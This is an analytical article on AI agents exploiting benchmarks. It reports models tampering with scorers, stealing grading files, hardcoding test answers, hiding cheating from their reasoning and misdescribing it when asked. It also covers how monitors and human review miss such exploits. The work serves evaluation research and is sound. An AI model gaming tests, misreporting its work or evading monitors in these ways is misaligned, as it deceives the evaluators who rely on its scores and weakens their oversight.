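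The judges' 57.1% includes programs that arrived at the shortcut through ordinary optimization, as well as runs in which an agent set out to cheat. For example, a standard method that predicts from the most similar known row would pick up the near-copies automatically. The basic instructions banned using the test labels but not looking up a customer's training values, so many of these runs exploited the shortcut without breaking the rules.

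The 54.0% is more troubling because the added rule named both kinds of overlap and told agents to discard any result they suspected of depending on them. Another language model examined what the agents had written in 681 runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking. The agents had identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in 59.3% of these runs, but most of those agents presented it as a successful strategy. They explicitly questioned its validity in only 16.6%.

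An even higher rate comes from an early version of *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. The agent must recreate an entire program, with exactly the same output, without seeing the original code. Rogero quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to use exploits in about 80% of its attempts, including elaborate efforts to steal the grading material from the testing software.

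The 80% figure includes failed attempts, so it does not show how much scores rose. Epoch AI describes the released version of the benchmark as resistant to cheating because agents cannot access the internet or the original code, and some tests stay hidden. The figure is evidence of how readily Opus 4.6 looked for exploits on difficult tasks, but it does not apply to scores on the released version.

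### Is an exploit within the rules fair play?

A robot team can argue that using a tactic the rules permit is legitimate. The organizers wrote the rules and every team could read them, so rivals had the same opportunity. No team can know everything the organizers intended, and a penalty for a permitted tactic would punish the team for the organizers' oversight. Some organizers take a similar view. RoboCup's *Middle Size Robot League* (2015), a rulebook for robot football, begins with the principle that rules should only ensure fair competition and encourage "technical and creative development", not describe how to play the game. By that standard, a crab walk is a legitimate invention because teams are free to develop their own ways of playing.

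Other organizers ban exploits in general terms. World Robot Summit's *WRS Partner Robot Challenge (Virtual Space) 2018* (2018) prohibits exploiting the rules and gives the example of "not trying to solve the task but trying to score". Teams that do so can receive negative scores or be disqualified. The JPL team's approach would have been hard to defend under such a clause.

FIRST says it relies on good faith because, although it could write rules for almost any situation, it prefers a game that people can understand. FIRST's *Conduct Rules* (2020) rejects tactics such as one team agreeing to sit out a match so that another can overtake its rivals in the rankings. The rivals lose ground through no fault of their own and can do little about it.

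A general ban on exploiting the rules is hard to apply because every team is trying to score. KAIST put wheels on its robot partly because a fall would have been so damaging, and a strict judge could have objected to the wheels. The judge would have had to decide whether the team was also trying to solve the task, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

Even if the team's argument succeeds, it settles only who deserves the prize. If every team in the Virtual Robotics Challenge had crawled across the rubble, the contest would have been fair, but DARPA would not have learned which robots could walk there. The argument is weaker for agent benchmarks, because people mostly use the scores to judge what a model can do. A general ban may also be less effective with agents, since the validity rule made little difference in BAITBENCH.

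### Is finding an exploit a sign of capability?

Some exploits take considerable skill. o3 had to debug its replacement for the Rust grader before it worked. Rogero describes a more elaborate case that Anthropic found in BrowseComp, a test of web research. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online and decoded them. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. Many weaker models could not have got that far, so an evaluator who records only a zero for such a run discards evidence of ability.

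The skill is real, but the benchmark score does not measure it. Suppose an agent solves a share *h* of the tasks honestly and uses a successful exploit on a share *e* of the rest. Its score is then:

score = *h* + (1 − *h*)*e*

An agent that solves 30% of tasks honestly and exploits half of the remainder scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. An agent that solves 60% honestly and exploits an eighth of the remainder also scores 65%. The score alone doesn't show that the second agent solves twice as many tasks honestly. The first agent may be better at finding exploits, but many exploits are as easy as copying a file, so it may only be more willing to use them.

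More capable models do not consistently use exploits more often. AISI found no clear trend in its cybersecurity tests and thinks that the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability. The studies that Rogero reviews report conflicting results. Exploit rates generally rose with capability in Cursor's audit and, except among Claude models, on the impossible tasks of ImpossibleBench. On SpecBench, a test of long programming tasks, more capable models used fewer exploits. A model's exploit rate is therefore poor evidence of how capable it is.

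How much an exploit reveals also depends on what the test is for. In a hacking test, finding an unexpected way into the target may demonstrate much of the skill being tested, as long as it would also work on a real system, but reading the answer in a configuration file the evaluators left behind by mistake does not.

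## What an exploit does to a one-off result

An exploit changes a result only when the entrant would otherwise have failed. An entrant with an honest success rate *p* therefore has an observed rate of *p* + *e*(1 − *p*), where *e* is the share of its would-be failures that an exploit turns into successes. If *e* = 0.3, an entrant with *p* = 0.2 rises to 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44, while one with *p* = 0.8 rises only to 0.86. The gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 42.

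If an entrant's honest work succeeds with probability *p*, and an exploit turns a failure into a pass with probability *e*, the entrant fails with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*). If every entrant has the same exploit rate, all the failure rates shrink in the same proportion and the expected ranking stays the same. But exploit rates vary widely between models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built CheatBench to compare them. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating probabilities of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, the next lowest, and 78% for Grok.

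Even the gap in cheating rates between the two most honest models on CheatBench could reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents would succeed on 50% and 30% of tasks without cheating. If exploits turn 11% of the first agent's failures and 39% of the second's into passes, their observed success rates are 55.5% and 57.3%, and the weaker agent ranks higher. Real distortions may be smaller, because CheatBench's figures describe behaviour on its own tasks, and many attempts to cheat on another benchmark would fail or be caught.

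### What one pass is worth

People often use a single pass to judge whether an entrant can do something. Bayes' theorem shows how far one pass should change their minds. Suppose an organizer thinks beforehand that an entrant has a 30% chance of being able to do the task. An able entrant passes 90% of the time, and an unable one passes 5% of the time by luck. After a pass, the probability that the entrant is able is:

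(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89

Now suppose undetected exploits rescue 30% of the attempts in which an unable entrant would have failed. Its pass rate rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.335, and the calculation becomes:

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.335) ≈ 0.54

From the same pass, the organizer can now conclude only that the entrant is slightly more likely to be able than unable. An able entrant is now only 2.7 times as likely to pass as an unable one, down from 18 times without exploits.

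This affects every entrant that passes, including the honest ones. Because an exploit could have produced the same score, an honest team needs other evidence, such as a video or a transcript, to restore confidence in its result. If the organizer could catch nine in ten exploits, a pass would again raise the probability to about 0.83.

Exploits make a failure only a little less informative. In this example, failing lowers the probability that the entrant is able from 0.3 to about 0.04 without exploits and to about 0.06 with them. An exploitable evaluation may therefore still help show what entrants can't do, provided that the task itself is not broken.

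### Picking the winner or the best run

Organizers and journalists focus most on the top result, which is also the one most likely to involve an exploit. If each of 16 entries has an independent 5% chance of containing a successful exploit, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%.

That figure concerns the whole field, but an entrant using a large exploit also tends to win. Suppose all 16 entrants are equally good and their honest scores vary randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The best honest score will usually be about 59. If an exploit adds 20 points, whoever uses it will typically score about 70 and almost always finish first. If each entrant has a 5% chance of using an exploit, the winner will have used one about 55% of the time. On Terminal-Bench 2, the top three entries were among those whose scaffolds passed answers to the model.

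The same thing happens when an evaluator runs one agent several times and reports the best run. o3 successfully tampered with the scoring code in 5 of METR's 24 kernel runs. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the task eight times and published the fastest kernel would have about an 85% chance of getting at least one falsified time, which would probably be the fastest.

When the score has no limit, a single exploit can distort the average of several runs. Suppose an agent earns an honest score of 1.0 in five runs of the kernel task, where lower is better. In a sixth run, it makes the timer read 0.001 milliseconds, which scores −6.9. The average is −0.3, better than the 0.47 that METR's own solution earned, even though none of the honest runs came close to 0.47. The median is still 1.0 because it resists an occasional extreme score, but it offers no protection once exploits appear in more than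 half the runs.

### Three ways to count a detected exploit

An evaluator who finds an exploit has to decide how to count the run. They can count it as a success because the scorer accepted it, count it as a failure because the agent did not do the task, or discard it and calculate the score from the remaining runs.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and an agent runs each task the same number of times. Without exploits, the agent's success rate is 0.8 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones. It uses no exploits on easy tasks but successfully exploits a random half of the hard runs. The evaluator detects every exploit.

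| Treatment of exploits | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rate, for comparison | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Count as successes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Count as failures | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Discard | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Counting exploits as failures makes the overall success rate too low, because the agent would have solved a fifth of the exploited runs if it had worked honestly. Discarding those runs gives the right rate for each kind of task but makes the overall rate too high, because it removes half the hard runs and reduces hard tasks from half of the data to a third.

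The evaluator could correct this by weighting the two kinds of task equally, which brings the total back to 0.50. But that works only if some honest runs remain on the hard tasks and the agent chose which runs to exploit at random. An agent may instead try the task honestly and turn to an exploit when it gets stuck. Of ten hard runs, it might then solve two, exploit five and fail three. Counting the exploits as failures now gives the honest rate of 0.2. Discarding them leaves two successes in five runs, a rate of 0.4.

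The most accurate treatment therefore depends on what the agent would have done without the exploit, which nobody observes. The honest rate lies between the first two treatments, because at worst the agent would have failed all the exploited runs and at best it would have solved them all. If the evaluator misses some exploits, even the lower figure may be too high.

Whether to count exploits as failures also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone deciding whether to use an agent for real work might reasonably count them as failures, since an exploited run leaves the work undone. When the purpose is to assess whether a model is dangerous, though, this may make the model look safer than it is, because the score doesn't show what the model could do if it stopped taking shortcuts.

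### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR faced this choice with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the three treatments gave very different results. METR was measuring the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model spends working.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as:

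chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half.

METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same type of scaffold. METR defined cheating as gaining score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

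| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

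The confidence intervals show why METR was right not to pick one estimate. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours each lie outside the other's interval. The intervals account for chance variation under a given treatment, but not for the possibility that the treatment is wrong. The choice of treatment alone can change the estimate by a factor of about 24.

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for measuring a model this capable, a problem that equal weighting can't solve. With the remaining tasks, METR could hardly rule out any horizon above 13 hours. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

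The estimate moved so far because very few tasks test the top of the range. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed some tasks partly because they were easy to exploit. But only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

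A rough calculation shows how much can depend on those five tasks. Suppose all five of the longest tasks take 30 hours and each is run six times. If *β* = 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would pass about 27% of the runs, or 8 of 30, and one with a horizon of 270 hours would pass 90%, or 27 of 30. Reclassifying about 19 runs could therefore decide whether a leading model's result is ordinary or extraordinary. METR's actual fit uses all the tasks and also estimates *β*, so this calculation shows only the scale of the problem.

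Estimates in this range were imprecise even without a dispute over exploits. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. Lee quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

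METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

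That was a sensible way to use a failed measurement, but the other evidence also had weaknesses. The benchmark scores came from the model's developer, and exploits could have affected them too. A trend is also a poor guide to a model that departs from it, and evaluators most need to notice such departures. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

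METR published a new set of results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Having more long tasks should make the estimate less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't settle how to count an exploit.

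### Why more runs may not help

Repetition is the usual remedy for a result that might be a fluke. If *q* is the observed success rate, the standard error after *n* independent runs is:

√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

The standard error shrinks as the number of runs (*n*) grows, but the result converges on the success rate with exploits included. If an entrant succeeds honestly 20% of the time and reaches 44% with exploits, the standard error after five runs is 22 percentage points, so the estimate is very imprecise. After 100 runs it is 5 points, and the 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 54% is narrow enough to look convincing but excludes the honest rate of 20%.

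When an exploit works only occasionally, repeating the run does help show whether an entrant is able. In the earlier calculation, one pass raised the probability that the entrant was able from 0.3 to 0.54. If an unable entrant has an independent chance of finding an exploit in each run, five passes out of five raise that probability to about 0.98, because an unable entrant would rarely pass all five.

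The outcome is quite different if the exploit recurs. Suppose that 30% of unable entrants have an exploit that works every time, the other 70% have none, and able entrants don't use exploits. One pass still gives 0.54. Five passes out of five give:

(0.3 × 0.9^5) / (0.3 × 0.9^5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.46

If an entrant passes every rerun, the organizer should be less confident that the result is honest than after the first pass. A perfect record is slightly more typical of a reliable exploit, because honest entrants sometimes fail. o3 exploited one RE-Bench task in all 21 of METR's runs, and another 21 runs of that task would probably have revealed little about its honest ability.

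An evaluator also learns less from repeated runs of the same task than from runs of different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes METR's original set for having only 14 tasks that took between one and four hours, the range that contained the leading models' horizons in 2025. Suppose those 14 tasks followed GPT-5's pattern, with a 50% pass rate on the mixed third. Running each task six times would give 84 runs, but their average would be only about as precise as the average of 19 independent runs. An exploit that works every time makes repeated runs even less informative, because it turns a task with mixed results into one that the model always passes.

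Some errors that repetition does not remove have little effect on comparisons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in the human completion times behind METR's estimates. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the estimated doubling time of those horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because the same human times apply to every model.

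Some models use exploits much more than others, so the effects don't cancel in this way. If newer models also use them more, counting exploits as successes makes progress look faster than it is. Counting them as failures could make it look slower, since newer models use some of their exploits on tasks they could have solved honestly.

A better test changes whatever the exploit depends on. Cursor's audit did this for retrieved answers by restricting internet access. An entrant whose trick relies on a simulator could similarly be tested on a physical course.

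### The same teams on real robots

Several teams that had competed in DARPA's simulator went on to the physical Trials in December 2013. Sixteen teams attempted eight tasks worth up to four points each. Six teams from the virtual round's top nine entered both rounds without merging and used an Atlas robot in the Trials:

| Team | Virtual round (out of 60) | Trials (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 20 |
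| Worcester Polytechnic Institute | 39 | 11 |
| MIT | 34 | 16 |
| TRACLabs | 30 | 11 |
| TORC, later ViGIR | 27 | 8 |
| Lockheed Martin (TROOPER) | 24 | 9 |

The two orders are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 (identical orders score 1, and unrelated ones average 0). With only six teams, two unrelated orders would agree this well two or three times in a hundred. The simulator scores therefore seem to have contained information about which teams would do well with a physical robot.

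The other three teams can't be compared so directly. JPL, the team most open about crawling, came fifth again, but it used its own robot, so its 14 points don't show how well a crawling Atlas would have done. The teams that had placed seventh and ninth merged and scored only three points.

Crawling could have done harm even if the rankings match well. If most of the leading teams gained a similar number of points from it, their order could have stayed the same even though their scores were too high. The virtual round also included driving and attaching a hose, and skill at those tasks could have kept the two orders similar. The teams then had months to write new software for the real robot, so a team that had relied on crawling had time to get the robot walking.

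The comparison also covers only teams that did well enough in simulation to receive a robot or funding. A team that tried to walk, fell and finished outside the top nine would have been the clearest victim of other teams' exploits. Without an Atlas, it had little chance to show in the Trials that the virtual ranking was wrong.

Near the cut-off, the virtual scores were a poor guide to the Trials results. TORC placed sixth in the simulator, three points ahead of Lockheed Martin, but Lockheed Martin beat it by one point in the Trials, using the Atlas that JPL had given up. Differences this small in a single event could easily be luck.

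A more direct check would compare the points each team earned by crawling through the simulated mud and rubble with its score on rough ground in the Trials, but DARPA's announcement lacks that breakdown.

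## How organizers detect exploits, and how much they miss

Detectors miss some exploits and raise false alarms about some honest runs. Because most runs are honest, false alarms can outnumber detected exploits even when the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose 2% of 1,000 runs contain an exploit, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It flags 18 exploits and 49 honest runs. Organizers therefore usually have people check the flagged runs, which removes most of the false alarms but doesn't find the two exploits the detector missed.

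### What people can see in a contest

Organizers of a robot contest can find many exploits by watching the runs. In the Virtual Robotics Challenge, anyone watching could see robots crawling through the mud, although the scoring software did not register it.

Video shows what a robot does but not always why that works. If the JPL team had not said it was exploiting the simulator's simplified geometry, viewers could not have told from watching its runs.

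Teams are more likely to disclose an exploit when they lose nothing by it. JPL's tactics were within the rules, but a team that had broken a rule would have had good reason to keep quiet. Sometimes a rival discloses the exploit, as the builder of a competing agent did with OB-1's stored solutions. Rivals know the task well and gain from exposing an exploit, but they have a motive to exaggerate, so organizers have to check their claims.

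### Implausible scores

An evaluator with thousands of agent runs can't read them all, and the simplest shortcut is to read only those with suspiciously high scores. METR began this way on RE-Bench. This method misses attempted exploits that fail or produce plausible scores, which is why METR found many more when it read every run of three tasks. It also doesn't work on most HCAST tasks, where an honest solution and an exploit can earn the same maximum score.

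For HCAST, METR used a *monitor*, a language model that reads transcripts and flags suspected exploits. The monitor was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short prompt asking it to point to the suspicious steps and estimate the probability that the agent had cheated on purpose. METR called the monitor crude, and both it and METR's other detection method raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose which runs people should read.

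METR compared the two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Together they found five exploits. Both methods found two of them, only the monitor found another two, and only the high-score check found the fifth.

Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping, a method called capture-recapture. The high-score check found three exploits, and the monitor caught two of those three. If the monitor also caught two-thirds of all the exploits, its four finds imply a total of 4 ÷ ⅔ = 6. In general:

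estimated total = (found by method A × found by method B) / found by both = 3 × 4 / 2 = 6

METR found five, so by this estimate about one escaped both methods. But the numbers are so small that a single case changes the estimate. If the monitor had missed one of the two exploits that both methods found, the estimate would have been 3 × 3 / 1 = 9. If it had caught all three that the high-score check found, the estimate would have been 3 × 5 / 3 = 5, with none missing.

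The formula also assumes that the two methods are independent, so that an exploit found by one is no more likely to be found by the other. That is doubtful, because a blatant exploit tends to produce both an absurd score and an obvious transcript. These easy cases increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The high-score check could not detect exploits that failed. METR did not calculate a total and concluded only that it may have significantly underestimated the number of exploits.

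### Held-out tests and altered files

Programming benchmarks can hide some tests from the agent. A program that contains the answers to the visible tests should then fail the hidden ones. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared this method with checking the test files for changes and with having a language model judge the finished program.

The researchers gave agents 154 difficult contest-programming problems. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder that held the problem, most of the tests and the script that ran them, and it could read or edit everything there. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The main comparison covered three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI.

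Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. After reading them, the researchers classified seven as exploits. They called another three heuristic solutions, which work on many of the tests without solving the general problem. For example, a program might solve small cases properly and print 0 for all large ones, because 0 is often right. The remaining four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case.

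The hidden tests also missed three of Claude's heuristic solutions, which passed them all because the benchmark's tests were too similar to one another. In other runs, Claude hardcoded the answers to a few tests but still failed some of the visible ones, so a search limited to programs that passed the visible tests would have overlooked those attempts. Hidden tests are therefore more useful for protecting a score than for counting attempted exploits. They also can't detect when an agent has copied a correct solution from the internet, because the copy passes every test.

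The check for altered files did worse, raising six alarms, all for Gemini. In five cases, Gemini had deleted the test script after its solution passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had removed a time limit from the script. The researchers counted that as an exploit, although the submitted program was correct and would have passed anyway. None of the six changes earned a point. The check also can't detect answers written into a solution, because that doesn't change the test files.

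### Monitors and the people who check them

The language-model judges did much better. GPT-5, which was given only the problem and the finished program, raised one false alarm and missed no exploits on the problems with clear rules. Most of the other judges made few errors on those problems, although the much older GPT-3.5 missed four exploits.

The finding of no missed exploits is weaker than it seems, because people reviewed 27 cases that some judge or automatic check had flagged and spot-checked only some of the rest. An exploit that no detector flagged would probably have counted as honest. Contest programs are also short and have a clear purpose, which may make exploits easier to detect. Gabor and colleagues note that ImpossibleBench found judges much less accurate on SWE-bench, where the code is longer and the goals are more complicated.

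Nine of the problems were faulty, and even GPT-5 missed two exploits and raised two false alarms on them. One problem asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions. For the input 1, any positive number paired with 1 was correct, but the grader accepted only the pair 20250126 and 1. An agent could hardly pass without hardcoding that answer. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine faulty problems but on only about one of the other 145. A judge who doesn't know that a test is wrong can't tell whether an agent is exploiting the test or working around its fault.

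GSO, a benchmark that asks agents to make real software libraries run faster, uses GPT-5 to check for gaming after its ordinary tests. GPT-5 receives the tests, an expert's solution, the agent's solution and a written description of what counts as gaming. It judges each attempt several times, and the majority verdict stands. GSO's builders checked hundreds of its detections by hand while tuning it. On average, GPT-5 flagged about 30% of the models' attempts. More than half of the flagged attempts, or 18% of all attempts, had passed the correctness tests. Only 1% to 5% of all attempts were flagged and also met GSO's full requirement, which is to achieve at least 95% of the expert's speed-up.

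One flagged solution, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to check quickly whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, because consecutive rows can be copied in one block. Its check looked only at the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes because 0, 2 and 4 are in the right places, and the program then returns row 3 instead of row 7. GSO's tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, which almost never expose the fault. A hurried programmer might write the same code without thinking about the tests, so calling it an exploit is partly a judgment about motive.

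Repeating the question to one model reduces random errors but not blind spots, because GPT-5 is likely to overlook the same thing every time. CAISI used three different reviewer models instead in the search that produced its exploit rates. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes what each reviewer received:

- a rubric listing the known kinds of cheating for that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything unexpected
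- the full transcript, with the agent's commands and their results
- the original score and the intended solution, such as the developers' own repair of a bug.

Each reviewer rated its confidence in any exploit from 1 to 10, gave a reason and listed the relevant messages. CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5. Averaging stops one overconfident reviewer from producing a false alarm, but it can also exclude an exploit that only a minority of reviewers recognize. If one reviewer correctly rates a subtle exploit 9 while the others rate it 3 and 2, the average is 4.7 and the exploit goes unreported.

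METR had also improved its methods by November 2025, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27, and people confirmed 14 of those as exploits. The other 13 were false alarms, about 3.5% of the runs without a confirmed exploit. The same monitor caught 95% of a collection of exploits that METR already knew about from other models.

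If it also caught 95% of the new model's exploits, it probably missed one at most. But a collection of known exploits leaves out any that nobody has found, so the real miss rate could be higher. Gabor and colleagues cite a miss rate of 16.7% for METR's monitoring of GPT-5 itself. At that rate, 14 confirmed exploits would imply about three missed ones.

A few missed exploits can inflate an estimate of a model's ability. When METR counted the 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures, its estimate of the model's time horizon fell from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended even more heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

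Evaluators test the other methods against human review, but reviewers make mistakes too. METR found it easy to recognize an exploit when the model described its strategy. Otherwise, the reviewer sometimes needed to know the task well and read the code closely. METR worries that people may become less reliable at recognizing exploits as models improve.

### Telling an exploit from an honest failure

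A monitor may detect that a score is too high for the work done, but not whether the agent cheated or made a mistake. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tests this with a task in which the agent has to match orders to delivery records. Its visible score is the share of listed orders that it has marked complete. The agent can raise this score without doing the work by removing orders from the list or marking them complete.

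Suppose three agents are each given six orders. The first records all six but gets three wrong. The second handles three correctly and marks the rest complete anyway. The third handles three correctly and deletes the rest from the list. All three have a visible score of 100%, though each did only half the work correctly. To label the runs, Kezendirane replayed each one, undid any manipulation and checked whether the score fell. In this example, the score falls to 50% for the two agents that manipulated the list or the completion marks, and stays at 100% for the one that only made mistakes.

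The main test used 60 runs by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They included 14 attempted exploits and 35 honest failures.

| Detector | Exploits caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether anything inflated the score | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given a list of two forbidden actions | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, asked whether anything inflated the score | 9 | 1 |
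| A program that checks for the two forbidden actions | 14 | 1 |

Rewording the prompt changed how readily the small monitor flagged work as an exploit, but didn't make it much better at telling exploits from legitimate work. Gemini, a more capable model, told them apart better, though its advantage is uncertain because the test included only 14 exploits. A simple program did better than both models on the exploits its author had anticipated.

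Kezendirane then scripted runs with an exploit that no prompt or rule mentioned: the agent adds easy extra orders to the list and completes them. An agent that has finished two of four required orders scores 50%. If it then adds and completes two extra orders, it scores 4/6, or 67%, although the required work is no further along. Gemini usually described this accurately but flagged none of the first 5 runs or the 25 new ones, even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. The small monitor flagged all 25 new runs when it had the full log. However, its explanations described things that had not happened, and in one version of the test it also flagged 15 of 25 similar honest runs, so its correct flags seem to be due more to luck than to understanding the exploit.

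Evaluators can test whether a monitor has found the right evidence by asking it for the exact steps of the exploit. In HackBench, a test in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the commands in each transcript are numbered, and the monitor has to list the ones that make up the exploit. A monitor that flags a run for an imaginary reason should do badly.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

AISI studied attempted cheating in its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, using a monitor that read each model's reasoning and actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the monitor found attempts in 14.1% of runs by GPT-5.4, 12.6% by GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% by GPT-5.5, 9.1% by Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% by Claude Mythos Preview.

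AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It then estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand. AISI does not publish that estimate, but treats the rates as lower bounds.

A monitor could also miss a larger share of cheating by some models than by others, which would distort the comparison. If it caught 90% of GPT-5.4's attempts but only half of Mythos Preview's, both models' true cheating rates would be about 16%. Nothing suggests that the gap in detection was this large, but different models tried different kinds of cheating, and some kinds may be harder to recognize.

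Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable. They often failed to mention it, and when they did report an action that AISI counted as cheating, they often described it as allowed. Some may have believed this, which makes the problem harder because even an honest answer can mislead the evaluator.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal a plan that the final program would hide. But The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorized in 40% of cases. A monitor that read only the reasoning could therefore have caught at most 13% of Opus 4.7's cheating and 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI could not do the same analysis for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

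An earlier pilot by METR and OpenAI was more encouraging. OpenAI did not normally show outsiders o3's full reasoning, so METR wrote a classifier and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to the model. OpenAI then sent METR the 15 cases the classifier rated most suspicious and 10 picked at random from the rest. METR read the reasoning in the flagged cases and confirmed that o3 had been thinking about exploits. The reasoning was terse and often ungrammatical but understandable.

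The pilot showed that the classifier's top choices were good, but it did not show that the classifier found most of the exploits. METR does not say how many of the 10 random cases contained one. Even if none did, a sample of 10 could not rule out exploits in as many as a quarter of the remaining queries. Each flagged example contained reasoning very similar to what o3 said openly in its output, so the pilot gives little idea of how well the method would work on a less open model.

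METR also warns against training a model to avoid whatever a monitor flags. The training may teach the model to exploit tasks in ways the monitor can't detect, and a low detection rate would then look like good behaviour. OpenAI has seen this happen in some of its experiments.

### Planted shortcuts

An evaluator can avoid some of these uncertainties by planting a shortcut and recording whether the agent takes it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder named "admin" to each of the 89 tasks in a revised version of Terminal-Bench 2. The folder held the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. Software in the test environment logged every time the agent read or changed these files.

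Five models each attempted every task under five different instructions. The table shows how often each model used the folder under three of those instructions.

| Model | No added instruction | Warned to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
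| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

The general warning roughly halved the rate for every model except Gemini, whose rate rose, though the increase could be due to chance. The general warning is the most realistic of these conditions, because an evaluator who knew about a leaked folder would remove it.

Roth and colleagues call their method "sound but not complete". Every alarm corresponds to a real access, but an agent that finds a different exploit triggers no alarm, so the rates are lower bounds on the overall rate of exploits.

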